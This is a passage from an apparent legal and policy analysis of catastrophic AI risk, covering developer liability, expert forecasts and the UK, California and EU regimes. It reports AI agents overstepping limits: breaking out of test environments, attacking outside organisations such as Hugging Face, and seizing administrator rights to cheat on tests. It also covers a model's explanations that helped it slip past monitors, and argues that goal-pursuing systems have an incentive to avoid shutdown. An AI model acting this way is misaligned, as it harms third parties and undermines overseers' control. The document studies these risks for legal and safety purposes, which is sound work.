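The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

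| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
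| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is only weakly reassuring, because a more capable model might have got past the obstacles. The newest Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, and the researchers could not say how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently towards a target it took to be real.

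### How common is this?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude got into outside organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises built by one partner company. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases.

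Four in 481 million is a very low rate, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to attack anybody. The first stage of the search found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. AISI's exercise gave the models an opportunity and a reason to attack, and the rate for Mythos 5 was 9 in 43. A jury could not infer from either figure how often an agent doing ordinary office work would attack an outsider. Anthropic considers such an attack unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

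However, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder misbehaviour by Claude, both in tests and in the company's own use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and these cases were much less serious than the break-ins.

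### Persistence, poor containment or something worse?

The simplest explanation is that the agents were too persistent. UK AISI thinks Mythos 5 acted to complete its task. Anthropic found that the models in its own four incidents pursued nothing beyond the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop it, and never tried to hide their actions. One finding about Hugging Face fits this explanation badly. Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. They were still trying to beat the test, but an agent pursuing only its own task would not have done this.

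Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives this view some support. It reports that no model broke out in the recent tests where the company used its own containment tools. But OpenAI's agents could reach only one service, and they got out by finding a previously unknown flaw in it. Weak containment also doesn't explain why the agents attacked somebody after they got out.

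Blaming the containment would not help a developer much in court anyway, since the developer is responsible for its own test environment.

The more worrying possibility is that models are beginning to pursue aims of their own. Anthropic has published case studies in which a model went against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. In its earlier tests, which used invented scenarios, models resorted to blackmail, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case.

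An experiment could help to distinguish persistence from aims of a model's own. Researchers would give an agent a task it can solve, let it finish, tell it that they are about to shut it down, and leave it a way to keep running. If the agent used it, with no sign that it suspected a test, that would be evidence of aims of its own, because it would have already finished its task. To test the containment explanation, researchers could put the same agent in a well-built environment and see whether it still kept looking for a way out.

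A model might pass only because it recognised the experiment, so real incidents would remain an important source of evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations, ideally independent, into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

A jury would not need to decide which of these explanations is correct. If an agent disables a hospital's computers, the patients are in the same danger whether it was persisting with a task or trying to harm them.

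### Could anyone have stopped the agents in time?

People stopped both attacks in July but noticed them late. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the agents' unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. Hugging Face shut out the intruders without OpenAI's help, and KQED reports that OpenAI took days longer to connect the attack with its own tests. OpenAI has also said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that its own infrastructure remained compromised after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

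A model's bad reasoning can make an attack harder for monitors to catch. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's explanations made its actions look justified. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

A developer that is slow to notice what an agent is doing can still switch it off, because the model that chooses the agent's actions normally runs on the developer's servers, however many outside computers the agent has broken into. The developer would lose that ability if the model copied its own weights elsewhere and found enough hardware to run on. According to the news site SOFX, this is one of eight routes to catastrophic sabotage listed in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic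 put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

Much of Anthropic's confidence came from the record of earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. That is the same kind of argument as the clean record of the steps in *Porter*, but it has an extra weakness because a model's misbehaviour is much easier to miss than a child's fall in a playground. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

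### Why would a system avoid being switched off?

The theoretical argument does not assume that a machine fears death. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running and to hold on to useful resources, because both make success more likely. Let q be its chance of achieving the goal if it keeps running, and s the chance that an attempt to avoid shutdown works. If being switched off means certain failure, then trying to avoid it raises the chance of success by

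s × q

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, and no chance if it is shut down. An attempt to avoid shutdown that has a 10% chance of working would then raise its chance of achieving the goal by 6 percentage points. A system that pursued only this goal would make the attempt, even if the goal were as ordinary as filing invoices. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved a version of this for simplified mathematical environments. In many of them, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which tends to mean avoiding shutdown.

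The proof is about perfectly optimal strategies, and nobody knows how closely trained models resemble them. A developer can also train a model to treat disobeying a stop order as a serious failure. If that failure counts for more than a 6-point better chance of success, the model has no reason to resist.

The events of July are better evidence that AI systems will acquire resources than that they will preserve themselves. OpenAI's agents collected administrator rights and access to a computer that somebody else was renting, among other resources, because these helped them to cheat. But some agents ended their own runs instead of preserving themselves. Their behaviour still fits the broader idea that a system does whatever serves its goal, which can include switching itself off.

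### From a break-in to mass deaths

Nobody was physically hurt in any of these incidents, so the claim that a loss of control could cause physical harm rests on argument. To cause such harm, an agent would have to get into something like a power grid and keep control while the operators fought back, or persuade people to do dangerous physical work for it. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 was written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

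That edition came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face. An updated one would contain more about the first two steps, but hardly anything about the last. A sceptic can fairly point out that an alert volunteer was enough to defeat Mythos 5's most elaborate attempt. But UK AISI says of its incident that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance.

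A prosecutor can now document the first two steps with logs instead of theory, which makes it hard for a developer to dismiss loss of control as a whole as fanciful. But the developer's experts could accept the logs and still deny that the later steps would follow.

### Would a risk of lesser injury be enough?

Section 3 covers any risk to health or safety, and *EGS* concerned a single child at a driveway gate. A prosecutor could therefore leave catastrophe out of the case and charge the developer with exposing the public to the risk of an escaped agent disrupting a computer system that somebody's safety depends on. In 2025, for example, the NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

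These incidents don't establish that AI systems would physically harm people. Hugging Face stores AI models and data, and Mythos 5 targeted a programmer. Someone who thinks the risk is real could argue that the agents chose targets because they were useful, not because they were harmless, and that in the replays a model acknowledged harm to a real person and carried on. A sceptic could reply that the harm was to that person's software, and that a model might well stop if lives were at stake. AISI could test this safely by repeating the replays with a simulated hospital as the target.

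AISI is a British employer whose tests led agents to attack outsiders, but its exercise would be an awkward first case under the 1974 Act. AISI belongs to a government department, and the Act does not allow the Crown to be a defendant. A private company that ran the same test in Britain would not have this protection.

If the prosecution proved the smaller risk, the developer would struggle to show, as a defence under section 40, that the cost of precautions was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Restricting internet access and monitoring agents as they work are fairly cheap, and AISI and Anthropic both adopted such measures within months.

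The narrower claim would justify better containment and monitoring, but probably not a halt to training more capable models, which costs far more and makes sense only if the possible harm is far greater. It also would not be enough under a statute that applied only above a threshold like California's 50 deaths or serious injuries, because advocates would then have to prove the last two steps as well.

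## How much can expert forecasts prove?

There are no records of an AI catastrophe, so the only figures for how likely one is come from people's judgement. Researchers have now asked thousands of people for their estimates.

### Two early attempts

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The survey had three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one.

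| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These medians are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second median should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency.

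The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts more carefully in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts argued in teams for several months and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar and the institute report that the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

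Both exercises came before nearly all the models and incidents that a prosecutor would rely on today.

### What do forecasters say now?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 leading forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

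The institute also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The newest figures on catastrophe, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Respondents mostly expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected people to use AI deliberately as a weapon. A purely financial disaster, which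 section 3 does not cover, would also count. These forecasts therefore don't directly measure the risk of the catastrophe in California's statute, although the two sound similar.

The panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%.

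### Did they predict the laboratory trial?

Most of these forecasts will take decades to check, but the Massachusetts trial of AI help for laboratory novices produced results within months. It is the best test so far of whether people who forecast biological risk understand their subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Dividing each group's median prediction for novices with AI by its median for novices without AI gives the risk ratio the group seems to have expected.

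| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, according to METR. Parry and colleagues stress that the superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists did worst. A court would care at least as much about the ratio of success rates with AI to those without it, because that measures what AI adds. The virologists came closest on this ratio. They greatly overestimated novices' laboratory skills, but they expected AI to make less difference than the other groups did. Their predicted ratio of 1.3 matches the trial's best statistical estimate for the three tasks together. With only 17 virologists, this could be luck, and none of the differences between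 the groups' predictions was statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After hearing the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The range also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group's estimates for that reason alone.

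That 0.3% makes it harder for a prosecutor to rely on the 1.5% from the earlier study. Experts gave the higher figure on the condition that AI matched top virologists, and AI had done so months before Parry and colleagues ran their survey. If the experts' reasoning had been right and widely shared, the new panel should have started at about 1.5%. The two panels consisted of different kinds of people, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's score. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat "the risk would be five times higher if X happened" as proof that the risk went up when X happened.

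### Numbers without a method

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. People have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

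Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can work out how often a very large asteroid impact should occur because they have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. The unknowns in AI concern technology and government, for which there is no comparable equation.

Without either of these, a forecaster can point to a record of good predictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this doesn't work for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster. The same rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so anyone who is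 unsure has a reason to estimate high.

This is a strong argument against the extinction figures, but it applies less well to misuse. Bioterrorism attempts and disease outbreaks have both happened, and *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases to estimate the risk. In its scenario, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The defence could challenge every assumption in that model, which it could not do with a 5% estimate that comes without one.

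Narayanan and Kapoor object only to some kinds of forecasting. They think it works for milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and Narayanan is one of Murphy's co-authors on the paper about the expert panel.

### Who answers, and what exactly are they answering?

In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reported how a Harvard audience answered almost the same question AI researchers had been asked in 2023. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, and its median was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5%. The two surveys were more than two years apart and worded slightly differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an evening event about AI and extinction are already worried about it.

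Selection can also skew expert forecasts, though less visibly. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers partly because they think AI will change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups concerned about extinction. Selection can also lower estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so some of their low estimates may come from people who have hardly thought about the question.

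AI Impacts has answered one common criticism of its survey, that only a handful of people answered questions about extinction. According to its *FAQ*, 97% and 95% of respondents received or answered the two types of question that mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also kept its invitations vague and offered everyone $50 so that people without strong feelings about AI risk would take part, but 85% of those it reached didn't reply.

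The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of respondents. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to compare when they define it differently. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, while the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. But the 272 experts could count $100 billion of financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", as catastrophic. An expert who expected AI to destroy trust in the news could have answered "likely" without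 expecting any deaths.

Even careful forecasters can misreport what a forecast measures. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute's standing panel for presenting one figure as the probability of rapid AI progress. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. A respondent could expect a quarter of the panel to choose it while being nearly certain that progress would not be rapid. The institute has since corrected its language, according to *Introducing LEAP*. A jury would therefore need to see the exact question behind every figure.

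### Is there a better alternative?

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions. They use words such as "negligible", which readers understand differently. Numbers also show when opinion is moving. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February.

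Asking people how their estimates would change if something else happened also lets others check whether their answers are consistent. The reply gives the example of somebody who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that if this happened he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times his original figure, so his three numbers are inconsistent. A barrister could do the same sum in cross-examination, but only if the witness had given numbers instead of just saying "very unlikely".

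Conditional questions also help to separate disagreements. Hadshar reports that, among tournament participants who answered a later survey, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and experts had put it at 2%. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 6%. So part of the original gap was about whether such AI would arrive, though a sixfold difference remained. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a further attempt to separate disagreements, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to the Metaculus employee, much of their disagreement came from fundamentally different views of the world, which more evidence about AI is unlikely to settle soon.

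The forecasters' near-term record is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI actually made on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

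Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory. A lawyer could therefore use their record to argue that today's risk estimates are too low or too high, and the record does not show which is correct. Picking out the best forecasters does not help either, because the institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

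### What do the forecasts mean per year?

To compare these figures with the ones that courts and regulators have used, it helps to turn them into yearly probabilities. If P is the probability over n years and the danger is the same each year, then

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in the 24½ years to the end of 2050. If the risk is the same every year, that is 1 − 0.38^(1/24.5), or about 3.9% a year. The panel also thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as later. This implies a 31% chance in the first nine and a half years, or 3.8% a year, so a constant annual risk is a reasonable approximation here.

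HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths is once in 5,000 years, or 0.02% a year, and the forecast is nearly 200 times that. The defence would point out that HSE's limit is for a single industrial site, whereas the forecast covers every AI system in the world. Two hundred chemical works that each just met the limit would together have such an accident about once every 25 years, which is close to the forecast rate.

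Forecasts of the larger catastrophe can be compared with HSE's limits for individuals, because if more than a tenth of humanity dies, an average person's risk of death is at least a tenth of the event's probability. The table assumes that "by 2030" and "by 2100" mean the end of those years.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Total | Per year | Each person's yearly risk |
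|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0012% | 1.2 in a million |
| Experts in 2026, by 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | 0.018% | 18 in a million |
| Experts in 2026, by 2030, rapid progress | 1% | 0.22% | 220 in a million |
| Superforecasters in 2022, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.028% | 28 in a million |
| Experts in 2026, by 2100, slow progress | 2% | 0.027% | 27 in a million |
| Experts in 2026, by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 0.14% | 140 in a million |

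Every row is above HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year, though the first is only just above it. Both forecasts that assume rapid progress also exceed HSE's limit for the public, 100 in a million a year. Even the superforecasters of 2022 implied that someone who lives through the whole period to 2100 has at least a 1-in-470 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. In *Squibb*, the Court of Appeal called a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,100 material.

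The biological forecasts are already annual, so they need no conversion. If the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% were right, AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. With 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, that is an average of 1,200 more deaths a year worldwide. For each of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the added risk of death would be 0.15 in a million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. Yet an epidemic with a 1.5% yearly chance would happen 75 times as often as HSE tolerates for an accident that kills only 50 people.

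### What would this prove to a jury?

Forecasts can show that informed people do not regard catastrophic AI risk as fanciful, so a developer could not credibly tell a jury that only cranks believe in the danger. The best evidence comes from the superforecasters, who were much less worried than the AI experts in 2022 but still put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 2%.

That shows only what forecasters believe, but the jury has to decide whether the risk itself is real. The forecasters' reasons would matter more than their percentages, which add little to persuasive reasons and shouldn't make up for unpersuasive ones. Some of the reasons would not hold up under cross-examination. Tournament participants suggested that AI might make the planet uninhabitable by cooling it, or kill people with nanobots. Others mentioned biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, which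 a court could take more seriously.

The forecasts can't establish how large the risk is. Even if a judge admitted the evidence, the middle half of a panel's estimates spans a 200-fold range, which is too wide to support a confident finding. People also disagree about what counts as a high probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her 15% estimate of AI doom as a sign of her optimism.

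The forecasts also provide no information about the model in the indictment, since nearly all the questions are about AI in general. The figures for 2030 come closest to measuring a present danger, and they are much smaller than those for 2100.

Forecasts would be more useful once the prosecution had proved a material risk by other means. In the 2025 biological study, experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On those figures, the precautions would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £850 million using HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death. A developer controls only some of those precautions, and the scenario is far beyond what the Massachusetts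 novices managed. But a developer defending itself under section 40 would need to answer a calculation like this one.

### What developers say about their own products

Statements by the people who build the models are a different kind of evidence. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Anthropic as saying that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. The company adds that the results "could be catastrophic" if the systems pursue dangerous goals or make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

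The first part of that statement is more useful to a prosecutor than any probability because it describes the state of Anthropic's own engineering. The company knows that better than almost anyone, and another expert can check the description against the published research. The second part is a prediction. A chief executive may have seen unreleased models, but otherwise has no better way to predict catastrophe than the forecasters do.

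AI developers have mixed motives for warning that their work could be catastrophic. Calling a product dangerously powerful can attract investors, and calling for regulation can lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. But a company's warnings could also be used against it in a later lawsuit or prosecution, so it has some reason not to exaggerate. These motives don't neatly offset each other, and a jury would have to weigh them for each speaker.

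The industry's scientists don't agree with one another either. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts it at 99%. A prosecutor would do better to ask what a company did after warning the public. If its directors called the danger serious and then refused to pay for a safeguard their own staff recommended, the jury would learn more from the refusal than from the warning.

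## What can regulators enforce if the risk is judged speculative?

If a judge decides that the catastrophic risk alleged in an indictment is speculative, the developer would have no case to answer under section 3(1), however poor its safeguards were. HSE could still try to stop the activity without prosecuting anyone, and some foreign regulators have powers that don't depend on proving the risk in court.

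### Chevron's corroded stairs

A prohibition notice is an inspector's order to stop an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector does not need a court's permission, and the notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. For a regulator worried about a frontier model, issuing a notice looks much easier than prosecuting.

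The UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) shows how such a notice can fail. In April 2013 inspectors visited Chevron's offshore installation, decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a notice. Chevron appealed in May, and in July it removed the metalwork and had experts test it. All of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which the inspection had damaged, and nobody had been at risk of falling through.

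The inspector argued that the tribunal should consider only what an inspector knew, or could reasonably have known, when serving the notice. Lady Black, speaking for all five justices, disagreed because the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal can therefore use later evidence to establish what the risk was when the notice was served. Otherwise a company could never get a notice cancelled if the danger had never existed, and might be prosecuted for breaching it. She did not blame the inspector, since inspectors often have to decide urgently and without full information.

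This is the reverse of *EGS*, where the driveway gates were dangerous before anybody noticed. Chevron's stairs were safe although the inspector thought otherwise.

### What would a tribunal do with a disputed model?

Suppose an inspector orders a London laboratory to stop testing AI agents because they might escape and interfere with hospital computers. The laboratory has 21 days to appeal, and in the appeal it can use any evidence it produces about the danger that existed on the day of the notice.

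Later evidence could also help the inspector. If researchers found six months later that the same agents could escape through a flaw nobody had noticed, the tribunal could take that into account. An escape by a newer model would help less, because the tribunal has to decide what the risk was when the inspector served the notice.

Chevron settled the argument in about three months because engineers agree on how to test steel. There is no British Standard for testing a frontier model, and the developer would run many of the tests itself. The Massachusetts trial of whether AI helps laboratory novices took more than a year and was inconclusive. Tribunals decide on the balance of probabilities, which is easier for a regulator to meet than the criminal standard. But an inspector who couldn't show that a danger probably existed could lose the appeal even if nobody had shown that the model was safe.

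A notice would therefore work best as a short pause while somebody runs a decisive test. Engineers can check fairly quickly, for example, whether a particular test environment has a route to the internet, but checking whether a model would help someone start a pandemic takes longer. If a developer had to wait a year for the answer, it would lose most of the model's commercial value even if the result was in its favor.

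### California legislates for a "speculative and remote" risk

In May 2025, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a hearing background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, called the risks from frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment but said the consequences might be catastrophic or even existential. Four months later the committee approved SB 53, a bill about those risks, which took effect in January 2026.

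SB 53 does not punish a developer for creating a catastrophic risk. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though his objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A committee analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the new bill as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach".

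SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law sets no standard for any of this. A prosecutor only has to show that the developer failed to publish a framework, broke it or misled people about it.

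The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". Lord Hope also used "material" in *Chargot*, but a California court need not give it the British meaning. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

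Information doesn't count if the public could already get much the same thing "from a source other than a foundation model". To claim this exemption, a developer making the marginal-risk argument can therefore compare its model with textbooks and websites, but not with a rival's chatbot. The exemption also covers only information. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph is arguably providing help that no textbook could.

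### What SB 53 misses

To reduce opposition, legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was killed or injured. Developers also don't have to report deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but the summaries are confidential. So although the law was written for risks that haven't yet caused a disaster, it often doesn't require developers to report the near misses that would show whether those risks are real.

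Developers can also change their promises, and a law that punishes only broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines.

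The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The framework duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed the ban.

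### Europe requires a "serious and substantiated concern"

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the risk itself. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model.

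The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate this. Unless the argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

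Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Such a concern is easier to prove than the risk itself. In the earlier example, a specialist who thought there was a 40% chance that a model could help a novice make a virus, and could support that estimate with test results, would have a substantiated concern, but an English civil court would not find on that evidence that the model could help.

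The same article lets the Commission restrict or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without repeating the words about a serious concern. A developer would probably argue that the EU courts should require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure. Under *Pfizer*, EU institutions already may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

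The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers on catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents, partly because its duties concern models on the EU market and some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

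### Nineteen days in June

In the fastest intervention so far, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, without anyone having to prove a risk in court. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, describes the wider arrangement as licensing in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

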